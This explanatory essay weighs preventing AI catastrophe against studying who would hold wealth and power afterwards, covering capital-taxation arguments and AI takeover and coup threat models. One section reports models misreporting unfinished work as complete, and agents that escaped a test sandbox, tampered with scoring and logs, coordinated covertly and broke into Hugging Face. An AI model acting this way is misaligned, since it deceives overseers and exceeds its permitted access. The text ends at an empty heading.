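# Is debating who would be strongest among the survivors a waste of effort compared with preventing AI catastrophe?

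## What the quarrel is about and who counts as a survivor

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether it is worth asking who would hold wealth, military power and political control once it has arrived. Some expect AI to kill everyone, or think this is likely enough that preventing it should come first. They want effort to go into technical research on making AI systems safe, safety rules, and agreements to slow or stop development. They object that debating who would be strongest takes survival for granted and uses time that could go into ensuring it. Their opponents defend aftermath research, which studies what will or should happen among the survivors. They answer that the balance of power may become difficult to change during the transition to advanced AI, that some disasters would leave people alive, and that humanity could survive and still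 have a bad future.

The quarrel intensified in the winter of 2025–26 over *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about inequality by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), dated 29 December. They argued that once machines can do every job, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when that happens, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital steeply and worldwide. In a note to his readers, Patel wrote that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up "controlling all the galaxies". He added that it was weird how little thought had gone into what to do about it. Critics replied that people killed in an AI catastrophe would own nothing.

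Some people who talk about owning galaxies mean it literally. They expect advanced AI to open up resources far beyond Earth, and they expect somebody to own them. The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus* describes how Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and writer on AI, spent several years telling friends in San Francisco that he wanted to buy galaxies. Once, when he had left the room, they debated whether he meant physical galaxies or a type of private plane, and when he came back he told them he meant physical galaxies.

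People in Silicon Valley were also voicing a more modest version of the same worry, that anyone who failed to get rich before AI made human labour worthless would belong to a "permanent underclass". The blogger Scott Alexander responded to that meme around the New Year in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which names Trammell and Patel's essay as one of its inspirations. The economists Tyler Cowen and Brian Albrecht and the technology analyst Ben Thompson each replied to the essay in the same period, Thompson in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. About a week after the essay came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed all three replies in *Dos Capital*. Alexander then published a clarification in *Open Thread 415*, before 13 January.

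The argument resumed later in 2026 over *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of a good outcome from the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*. In its epilogue, wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent ownership of resources in space. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that such a future would be better than almost any alternative but objects to treating the permanent inequality as tolerable.

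Alexander was attacking well-off people's scramble to become richer before a deadline, which is a narrower target than aftermath research. He calculated in his clarification that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million, so modest savings would keep a person as comfortable as today. In the same clarification, he called coups by AI company executives and rule by a tiny number of technology oligarchs serious concerns that people should fight. A good reason to stop asking how to end up rich therefore doesn't justify ignoring how power will be divided.

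Opponents often call people who expect catastrophe "doomers". The word is more common on social media, in podcasts and in the technology press than in research papers. Some of the people it describes have adopted it. Others dislike it because it suggests that they have given up, when they are campaigning to change the outcome. It is also a poor way to classify people. Thompson is optimistic about human work, yet in Stratechery he finds a scenario in which nobody can control AI more realistic than one in which human owners keep their property. Mowshowitz thinks the galaxy-owning world makes little sense, but in *Dos Capital* he still calls the discussion worth having. "Prevention-first objection" is a better name for the claim that aftermath research wastes effort needed for prevention, because a person can make that claim without being sure of doom, and expecting doom doesn't commit anyone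 to it.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Trammell and Patel's argument rests on the slightly different idea of full automation, in which AI and robots can replace human labour everywhere and workers are no longer a bottleneck. They treat such machines as capital that people own. Many of their critics see the same machines as minds that could outplan their owners. Mowshowitz lists the galaxy scenario's assumptions, including that humans will go on making sensible investment decisions "in a world in which their minds are overmatched". Much of the misunderstanding between the two sides in January came from this difference.

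Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Both sides of the quarrel need the concept, for opposite reasons. A superintelligence that isn't aligned would pursue other goals, and people's shares in companies would probably stop mattering. An aligned one would pursue the goals of a particular company, government or person, which may not be fair to everyone else, so they have reason to ask whose goals it serves.

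An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. People can live through the second kind. If a small group used AI to set up an extremely cruel tyranny that nobody could ever remove, the catastrophe would be existential even if billions survived. Research on preventing catastrophe therefore overlaps with research on its aftermath. Someone trying to stop an AI company's executives from seizing a government is working on how power is divided, and is also trying to prevent an existential catastrophe if the seizure would be permanent and terrible. The objection that prevention should come first applies most clearly to work on outcomes that would be unequal but otherwise good.

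Lock-in happens when an arrangement of power or values becomes so entrenched that later people cannot change it. Great fortunes have seldom lasted forever, and Trammell and Patel mention two of the usual reasons, large wars and heirs who squander their inheritance. If AI makes the world more stable, gives people firmer control over their wealth after death, or keeps owners from dying, those shocks could disappear, and the initial distribution of wealth would then matter far more than it ever has.

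People disagree about whether that has to happen. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, the rich end up with the galaxies because people are allowed to sell their claims. *Contra AI 2040* treats that permission as a design choice and proposes banning such sales. It also suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light-years at first and leaving each further shell of space to a later contest or civic process. The post says these ideas came from "a few minutes of thinking", and an obvious way round the later contests, raised in discussion, is for people to copy themselves to gain more shares. Still, the ideas show that not everything has to be settled on the day advanced AI arrives.

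### Two meanings of "survivors"

Survivors are the people, states and institutions that still exist after advanced AI arrives. The word covers two different situations, and people often use arguments about one against the other.

In the first, AI arrives without a catastrophe and the survivors are more or less everyone. Their relative strength, meaning how wealth, military power and political control are divided among them, depends on who owns the machines and who can give them orders. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, for example, people receive claims on resources in space and may trade them for assets on Earth, so those who were already rich buy up other people's galaxies. Nobody starves, and even the poorest are rich by the standards of 2026. *Contra AI 2040* compares this with the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary citizens received shares,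 mostly sold them cheap, and within a decade saw control pass to a few hands. It also argues that the inequality would affect how long people live, as well as how much luxury they enjoy. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and in the very long run lifespan depends on usable energy, so a person with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand. The person with one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time, but if one accepts the physics and the time scale, it is hard to dismiss objections to the gap as mere envy.

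The other situation follows a partial catastrophe, a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves the survivors able to rebuild. For example, two nuclear powers might race to build superintelligence, and the one falling behind might attack the other's data centres rather than accept defeat. The exchange might then escalate until both had lost their major cities and much of their farming. A country far from the fighting, with intact ports, good harvests and a working government, would be no richer than before and might well be poorer, but it would be far stronger relative to the rest of the world. Shares in AI companies would be worth little, while grain, fuel, spare parts and soldiers would be worth a great deal.

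The objection that "the dead own nothing" applies differently to the two cases. It challenges the premise of the galaxy scenario, which requires that humans survive the arrival of superintelligence and remain in charge. A study of recovery after a nuclear war already assumes a disaster, so it can't be faulted for forgetting that things might go wrong. A critic of that study needs a different argument, perhaps that extinction is much more likely than a disaster some people survive, or that the same hours would do more good if spent on avoiding both.

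Humans might also survive but own so little that their relative strength hardly matters. If the law lets AI systems own capital, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to the AIs that somebody has told to seek them. People would then be dividing a shrinking remainder. The galaxy scenario requires humans both to survive and to remain owners.

### Four claims inside one objection

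The prevention-first objection usually arrives as a single complaint, but it contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. There will probably be no survivors. Trammell and Patel do not argue against this. They say that they are exploring what follows if AI brings about a world of capital-driven growth, and they leave most other consequences of AI aside. Alexander's post has a related picture, with a "vast ocean" of annihilation on one side, a vast continent of plenty on the other, and a "tiny shoreline" between them on which oligarchs capture everything. It is an image without probabilities attached. It also makes two points at once, since the shoreline is narrow partly because Alexander expects extinction to be a large possibility and partly because he expects nearly everyone to do well if it doesn't happen. Only the extinction half supports putting prevention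 first.

2. The questions can wait. On this view the survivors, if there are any, will have time to settle their affairs, perhaps with excellent advice from the machines. Thompson doubts, in Stratechery, that inequality after full automation is a problem that anyone must address "right here right now". His reasons have little to do with preventing catastrophe: he thinks a world of such abundance would be good for everyone, and he worries about discouraging investment that AI needs today. So people who want AI built faster can share this claim with people who want it stopped. Its weak point is lock-in. If shares of power harden during the transition, waiting until afterwards means waiting until it is too late.

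3. Nobody can answer the questions now. Daniel Eth, whom *Dos Capital* quotes, says he has no idea whether a world with advanced AI would do better to tax wealth, consumption or something else, because the assumptions behind the textbook case for taxing consumption may not hold there. Seb Krier makes a more general complaint in the same post: long-range predictions pile assumption on assumption, and he rarely finds them solid enough to act on decisively. Albrecht admits to having no good intuition about galaxies in a thousand years and draws a different moral, that building up from basic economics seems reasonable. Mowshowitz doubts that "wealth" and "consumption" would even mean much by then. All of this concerns the far future of the galaxy scenario. It says much less about who could feed themselves in the two years after a nuclear war, or about who should be able to give orders to an AI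 system next year.

4. Discussing the questions does harm. Here there are two mechanisms. One is that talk of winners speeds the AI race. According to *Contra AI 2040*, the scenario's own team worries that people who expect bargaining power to decide their share of the future will jockey for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. The post adds that people who believe the music stops when advanced AI arrives have reason to take reckless bets and to fight any safety measure that might delay their payday. It sees signs of this in the "permanent underclass" memes, though it offers no measurements. The other mechanism is crowding out, in which one cause gains attention, staff or money at the expense of another. A researcher who spends a year on taxing galaxies may be a researcher who would otherwise have spent it on alignment, or may be an economist who would never have gone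 near the subject.

These claims would justify different responses. A high chance of extinction lowers the priority of aftermath research, but a small amount might still be worth funding. If discussion does harm, research could be a mistake even if it cost nothing, and the sensible advice would be to keep quiet. There is also some tension between the claim that the questions can wait and the claim that nobody can answer them now, because postponing an unanswerable question makes sense only if it will become answerable before the decision is made. If the companies and governments that build advanced AI will settle the division of power as they build it, they will be answering the question whether or not anyone has studied it.

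## The case that preventing catastrophe comes first

People who put prevention first rarely set their argument out in steps. A strong version, put together from what they write in posts and comment threads, goes like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. On the present course they will probably succeed before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.
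2. A superintelligence with other goals would probably kill everyone, or at the least leave people with no say over what happens.
3. Such a system would have no reason to honour share certificates, title deeds or constitutions. Those count for something only while somebody powerful enforces them.
4. A person who wants to rule the world through superintelligence also needs it to be aligned. If it isn't, the would-be ruler probably dies along with everyone else.
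5. Time and capable people are scarce, and debates about who gets what use up some of both.
6. If prevention works, people can deal with the division of wealth and power afterwards.

So, for now, effort should go into prevention.

People can accept this argument without being certain of doom. They disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and whether the division of power can wait. But the claims about property and would-be rulers apply to selfish people as much as to generous ones. Someone who cares only about getting a large share of the future still needs alignment to work, because otherwise they get no share.

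### What the inequality debate takes for granted

Mowshowitz has no quarrel with the logic of Trammell and Patel's essay. In *Dos Capital* he separates the assumptions they state from the ones they leave unsaid. They say that AI will make the world stable enough for fortunes to pass down the generations, that returns on capital will stay high, that machines will replace all labour, and that governments won't redistribute much. He thinks they also need four things that they don't argue for:

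- The universe goes on supporting human life, and people thrive in it.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although machines can outthink them.
- Private property holds indefinitely and at any scale, galaxies included.

If all eight assumptions hold, inequality grows without limit, which Mowshowitz calls basic math. The essay's proposed taxes also require a human government that can still collect taxes from the richest owners.

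Mowshowitz complains that the hard problems all lie in what the essay leaves unsaid. In the world it describes, people have nothing left to sell because machines do every job better and more cheaply. People would presumably make poor soldiers too. Mowshowitz endorses the reasoning of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who argues that the human share of capital goes to zero, as does the human share of useful capacity for violence. Humans can then no longer use threats as leverage, and they lose control of the state. The machines that make capital so valuable in the essay therefore also weaken the position of the humans who own it.

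The law can't easily prevent this. Mowshowitz thinks that if AIs may not own anything, they will find it very hard to trade and operate, and the property system will stop working properly, but that if they may, they will end up with the capital. He adds that they might then cooperate to take what humans still have while respecting one another's claims, as others have often done to groups with a lot of wealth and little power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

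Listing an assumption doesn't show that it is false. Mowshowitz grants Trammell and Patel's premises for the rest of his post and argues about taxes. He would do a "happy dance" if he were offered a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even with other people owning the galaxies, provided the politics were stable. But he objects to forgetting that the argument began by assuming the worst problems away.

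His criticism is also much stronger against debates about galaxies than against debates about anything nearer. He doubts that anyone could collect a tax across interstellar distances, but thinks a wealth tax would be quite feasible on one planet if the main powers wanted it. Someone can therefore agree with nearly everything he says about galaxies and still ask who will control those powers in ten years.

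### Would property survive?

*On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post from the same debate, argues that property has always depended on force. The Aztecs were extremely rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. By some estimates Venezuela has the world's largest oil reserves, but it has little military power to protect them. Similarly, if the chief executive of an AI company had aligned a superintelligence to himself, he would hardly step down because the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

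A superintelligence would have a larger advantage over human property owners than Spain had over the Aztecs. Even if it followed legal procedures, it could get people to sign their property away. Having many AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people. The AIs might respect each other's claims because that takes fewer resources than fighting, but that arrangement wouldn't include humans.

Suppose instead that developers succeed in making an AI that cares about humanity's interests. According to the post, there is no reason it would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed at the time. So owning AI stock does you no good if alignment fails and little good if it succeeds in this way.

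Scott Alexander replied in the comments with a third possibility, in which existing institutions could survive. AI companies train their models to follow written specifications, which are roughly what you would tell a good remote worker: serve the users, obey national law, don't embarrass the company, and defer to a corporate board that can change the rules. Alexander expects governments to get themselves added to that board once they see the national security stakes. He also expects superintelligence to arrive so soon after AI that works like a remote employee that nobody will switch to a different approach. In that case the people in charge would be rich and attached to the present order, and a revolution would be as hard to organise during the arrival of superintelligence as at any other time. Policymakers would then ask their aligned AIs how to get through the longer future safely.

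Other commenters denied that models follow their specifications even now. One wrote that if they did, they wouldn't cheat at programming tasks, and that a rule a model breaks there won't hold in stranger situations. Another thought this went too far, because training had rewarded that kind of cheating and models might have learned it as a local exception. Alexander partly conceded, saying he hadn't meant that today's models are fully aligned, only that to the extent they are aligned, it is in this way. He argued that if humanity survives, somebody will have found a method that keeps working in new situations, and he didn't see why that method would be less likely to come from this approach than from another.

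That is a reasonable defence of taking the scenario seriously, but it assumes that people survive. Alexander himself says that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". He and his critics disagree about what a successful alignment method would look like, and someone could agree with him about that and still put prevention first.

A longer rejoinder examined the Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification. Most of the Spec deals with a chatbot's users and how they might misuse it. It forbids models to gather resources or evade shutdown, although OpenAI also wants automated researchers that pursue large projects on their own. It also tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, which seems to conflict with the idea that they will uphold property rights. This last point probably doesn't refute Alexander's theory, since an AI can obey property law without policing anyone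 else, and if every powerful AI did so, little enforcement might be needed. It is harder to answer the objection that rules written for a chatbot don't suit a superintelligence.

Participants in the thread also argued about coups. Using OpenAI as his example, Alexander said that a chief executive who wanted the models to serve him personally would have to replace the alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, have them change every important model over several months, and avoid whistleblowers throughout. The company would also need a lead so large that no rival or government could respond. Critics answered that Stalin rose by appointing loyal people, that a whole company might turn its AI to its own advantage even if one man couldn't, and that someone could replace the specification at the last moment through a series of harmless-looking steps.

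Alexander's own picture of success, the ending of *AI 2027* in which a committee of officials and executives controls the AIs, isn't very reassuring. Investors become extremely rich, but they always remain below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". If that is right, buying AI shares is a poor way to secure a place in the future, but who sits on the committee could still matter.

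One commenter criticised *On Owning Galaxies* for spending much of its argument denying that humans will be around and in control, when the claim under discussion was about how they would divide resources if they were. The defence was that the post's targets think present shareholdings are likely enough to decide the future that people should worry about it now. It is fair to answer that belief by saying the starting conditions probably won't hold. *Contra AI 2040*, the later post on permanent inequality, avoids the problem by mentioning the doubt about human survival and control, then openly setting it aside.

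### A ruler would need alignment too

Some people reject talk of owning galaxies but still fear that whoever builds superintelligence will rule through it. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* cited Yudkowsky's answer to a similar thought. He thinks nobody knows how to get a powerful AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. He doesn't see teaching an AI morality as the main difficulty. Someone who can't safely get an AI to copy a strawberry can't safely use one to rule an empire either.

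"A conversation on concentration of power" develops this argument through a dialogue, based on real conversations, between two characters named Norm and Joe. Norm fears that a few technocrats will use superintelligence to rule forever. Joe agrees that they could, but thinks it much more likely that they would die with everybody else. As an example, they imagine that Elon Musk has told an AI to terraform Mars.

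The AI might do exactly what Musk says. Terraforming Mars takes an enormous amount of material, and Earth is a nearby source, so the AI would use up the Earth. Musk could add an instruction to leave enough for people to live on, but then the AI has to decide how much that is. No list of instructions will cover every case, so at some point the AI will have to judge what he would have wanted.

Norm suggests an AI that follows Musk's intentions instead. That AI would have to work out whether it may cut down all or even half of California's redwoods for solar panels if that gets him to Mars a few months sooner. It would also have to work out what to do when people object, perhaps with an army. It could ask Musk about every such choice and become hopelessly slow, or it could build a very accurate model of him and predict his answers.

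Even an accurate model causes problems, because people aren't consistent. Musk would answer the same question differently depending on how the AI phrased it. He has also changed over the years, so the AI must choose which version of him to serve. And it can't stay neutral, since every conversation changes him a little. If he gets drunk and orders it to reach Mars at once, whatever happens to the redwoods, obeying will destroy things he cares about when sober. An AI that obeys him will also have a reason to steer him towards demands that are easy to meet, and Joe expects that to end with the AI controlling him like a puppet.

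To avoid all this, an AI would have to care about what Musk would endorse after reflection and about the sort of person he was becoming. Norm recognises this as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, applied to one man. Getting an AI to care about this is nearly the whole alignment problem. Joe grants that an AI that served a petty ruler without wrecking him could probably exist, but says it would be very hard to build one on purpose. He expects that in most attempts "the creator and everyone else die".

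Joe does concede that present AI already helps with surveillance, censorship and the manipulation of officials, and that people will have to deal with this whatever else happens. He also accepts that if somebody solved alignment completely, they could perhaps aim the result at one person. He suspects that singling out one human being, whether awake, asleep or on drugs, could be harder than aiming at everyone, but he also finds it plausible, as Norm suggests, that this remaining step might be trivial. The danger would then be real. Some people, if they controlled the AI, would want everyone's wishes to count equally, and many others would be kind enough for the result to be tolerable, though still a dreadful waste. With a moral monster in charge, "the future is toast". Joe wants a civilisation that solves alignment and also aligns its AI to everybody. He treats the technical problem as far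 more urgent because he thinks governance and transparency could deal with the rest.

The reasoning is persuasive for an AI with almost unlimited power and a vague order to carry out, but a dictatorship may not need such an AI. Mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and an automated secret police could keep a regime in place, and all of them seem to need less capable AI than killing everyone would. These systems would only have to be as dependable as a decent police force, and a ruler could keep inspecting and correcting them because they couldn't yet outwit him. So the dialogue gives good reason to doubt that anyone could rule permanently through superintelligence, but much less reason to doubt that someone could establish permanent rule before it arrives.

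People who give priority to prevention disagree about how remote the danger of oligarchy is. In January, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander treated capture by oligarchs as a very narrow range of outcomes between extinction and abundance. In July, introducing the *AI 2040* scenario to his readers in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he wrote that the likely outcome of an uncontrolled rush to superintelligence was "oligarchy or extinction". The two views can be reconciled, since the July remark covers only futures in which governments fail to get control, but he still seems to treat oligarchy as a considerably less remote outcome in July than in January.

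### Can developers keep models to their goals?

The argument depends on the claim that developers don't know how to make AI pursue the goals they intend. By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about this, all from systems well short of superintelligence.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in the spring by Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, contains the most detailed complaint about everyday use. It draws mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models since replaced by newer ones. On long and difficult tasks, the models skipped the awkward parts, stopped early and wrote reports implying that they had finished. They quite often cheated without saying so. When the researcher asked directly whether a model had completed its instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. Having another AI check the work helped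 only partly, because misleading reports sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when it had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.

Redwood's explanation is that training rewards work for looking good, especially where nobody can easily check it. Redwood doesn't claim that the models have coherent goals of their own or commit deliberate sabotage, and says the researcher's tasks were unusually hard, which made the problem more visible. It gives about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expects something similar to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. Alignment research is largely work of that sort.

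A more dramatic incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and got online. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

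OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the ExploitGym test within four hours. They then spent days on coordinated research into making the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

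This is better evidence for the prevention-first argument than a chatbot exaggerating its work. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep the agents contained and some of the world's best-paid engineers to do it. By OpenAI's own account, the agents' conduct also went against the purpose of their tasks. However, the models were running with reduced safeguards in a test that asked them to hack, so the surprising part was whom they hacked and why. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that they had acted without malice, "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that worked out what another one was doing, called it malicious and declined to take part.

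None of this comes close to showing that AI will kill everyone. The July agents behaved as if they wanted a high score, which is far from trying to exterminate humanity. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which predates these incidents, argues for optimism on the grounds that models aren't yet clever enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody has seen one plotting to take over the world. The July break-in weakens that optimism because the agents did conspire, though only over a test. The lack of observed takeover plots is only modest comfort, because models that had no chance of taking over had little reason to plan it.

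Redwood thinks the present kind of misalignment would eventually be catastrophic for humanity if nobody fixed it, though it grants that the path to catastrophe is complicated. In one path it describes, a system that learns to seek the appearance of success could come to care about it over longer periods and on a larger scale. The system would then go from tampering with a score to tampering with whatever might later reveal the truth, including the people in charge. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, calls today's AIs "slightly misaligned" and easy enough to get useful work from, but fears that they will become less aligned as they grow more capable. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with both forecasts but don't confirm them.

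Even a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Alexander said that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, but another commenter was surely right to object that it depends on how the AI is misaligned. Evidence that developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended is of little help in predicting which goals it will have instead.

The July investigation couldn't settle much of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a member of the team gave a personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants future inquiries to establish, including which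 training runs produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR thinks such a full investigation could take weeks or months.

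## The case for asking who will hold wealth and power

Suppose developers succeed in making AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. People survive, and the economy grows faster than ever. Those who want to study the aftermath still have two worries. One is that the wealth gap between the richest people and everyone else will widen and nothing will narrow it again. The other is that governments and companies will stop needing people and will treat them worse as a result. Someone could accept either worry without the other.

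### Why fortunes would keep growing apart

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely. Rich people save more than poor people and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts the growth. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, has never been much use without workers. A worker who already has two hammers gains little from a third. So as rich people accumulate capital, each extra machine earns less, while workers earn more because they have more equipment to use.

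They compare this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one owner gains by digging another oasis. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before, and everyone else benefits.

Machines that could do every job would end this correction. An extra robot wouldn't need a worker to operate it, so robots would stay useful as their number grew, and their owners would receive a growing share of all income.

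Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly firms switch between capital and labour when relative prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where K is capital and L is labour. That exponent is negative when σ is below one and positive when it is above one.

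If capital starts with a third of all income and the amount of capital per worker doubles, capital's new share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on capital falls by 75% relative to wages, and capital's share drops to 20%. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls by about 30% relative to wages, and capital's share rises to 41%. Ten doublings in total would raise it to 94%.

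So far, most evidence puts the elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital doesn't substitute easily for labour in the American economy. Their forecast therefore implies a break with the past, and it depends on what machines will be able to do.

A rising capital share would first make incomes about as unequal as ownership. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. If everyone then saved the same fraction, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at some high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets everything. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

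They don't expect it to settle there, because some people will go on saving more than others and big investors can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%.

Small differences in growth rates can produce enormous differences in wealth over a century. If two people start with $10,000 each, and one's fortune grows by 20% a year while the other's grows by 15%, after 100 years the first will have about $830 billion, roughly 70 times the second's $12 billion. The second person could have earned the same 20% return but spent a quarter of it each year. Both end up rich, but the second person's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2%.

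Income gaps between countries would widen too. Poor countries have caught up by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive, but this stops helping when production doesn't need workers. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital it had at the start.

### Would people still pay for people?

Workers might keep a large share of income because people want some things from other people, such as concerts, football matches and bedside care. Trammell considers this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and begins by showing how well it could work. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K now stands for the machine-made goods she consumes and L for the human-made ones. The most satisfaction she can get from machine-made goods is ten times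 the most she can get from human-made ones. But each extra machine-made good adds less to her satisfaction as she consumes more of them, while the supply of human work stays fixed.

If L stays at 1 and prices track the value of one more unit of K or L, about 9% of her spending goes to human workers when K is 1. That share rises to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A fairly mild taste for live music could in principle leave human performers with nearly all the income in an economy full of robots.

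Trammell doubts that spending will shift to work people want done by humans, such as live performance, because people would also bid for other scarce things, such as unspoilt beaches and historical artefacts. Governments may never have enough military equipment, since each needs more than its rivals. Watching a human performer also takes time that people could spend on something better.

Trammell's most interesting argument is that new products can draw spending away from human work. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But inventors later gave people cars and telephones to buy. Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income without reversing it. He says his arguments vary in rigour. They concern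 shares of income, so wages could still rise in absolute terms.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They accept that it would slow growth more than a similar tax would today, because saving would drive growth directly. They favour it anyway because they see no other way to keep ownership, and the power that comes with it, widely spread.

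They would tax large inheritances most heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. People tend to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, so this should reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive would. Owners can't move land and other natural resources abroad, but a tax on these could raise only about 5% of income. They also suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money, pushing fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, and requiring the very rich to spend a minimum amount each year.

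The main tax would be hard to collect. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. At 100% a year, it takes less than a year. The country that attracts the most capital might then outgrow the rest of the world combined and become too strong for anyone to punish. So whether the tax is possible could depend on how countries compare at the start.

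In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz points out that an inheritance tax would raise little if the rich no longer died. He thinks the spending rule could make people waste a large part of the reachable universe. Trammell has kept working on the question, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, June 2026) classifies the main proposals for sharing the gains with everyone.

Albrecht's objections, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), rest on ordinary supply and demand. He finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor and push capital's share up, perhaps to 70 or 80%, but he doubts it will reach 100%. Capital accumulates only while it earns enough for people to keep saving, and rapid progress raises that threshold by making equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return on top, a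 new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Accumulation stops once the return falls below that.

Albrecht calls the world without a labour share a knife-edge, which seems too strong, because any return that stays above the hurdle eventually leads there. Nobody knows whether returns would stay that high. Human work doesn't have to become worthless for this to happen. In a formal model by Restrepo (2025), wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share still goes to zero because computing keeps expanding. Whether the share falls all the way to zero hardly matters for who holds power, because owners who receive 80% of all income already have most of what money can buy.

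His case against the tax is harder to dismiss. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of their return, capital must earn 8% before tax, so people save less until capital becomes scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from escaping it by moving capital abroad, but they could still decline to build more. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more a tax shrinks the capital stock.

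That is a serious problem for the decades when most people still live on wages. It matters less once wages are a small share of income, because people without capital then depend on transfers from those who have it. Albrecht also treats inequality as the split between labour and capital, which he admits is a big assumption. This leaves out the gap between someone with a small pension fund and someone who owns a galaxy, which is what Trammell and Patel mostly worry about.

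The harm the tax would do also depends on its purpose. Mowshowitz notes that a very small tax would keep everybody in luxury in such a rich economy. Trammell and Patel concede in a later note that, where capital alone drives growth, a flat tax on consumption, shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving at all. But ownership would still end up in very few hands. A tax could therefore prevent poverty with little harm, but preventing concentrated ownership would greatly reduce growth.

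### When nobody needs people's work

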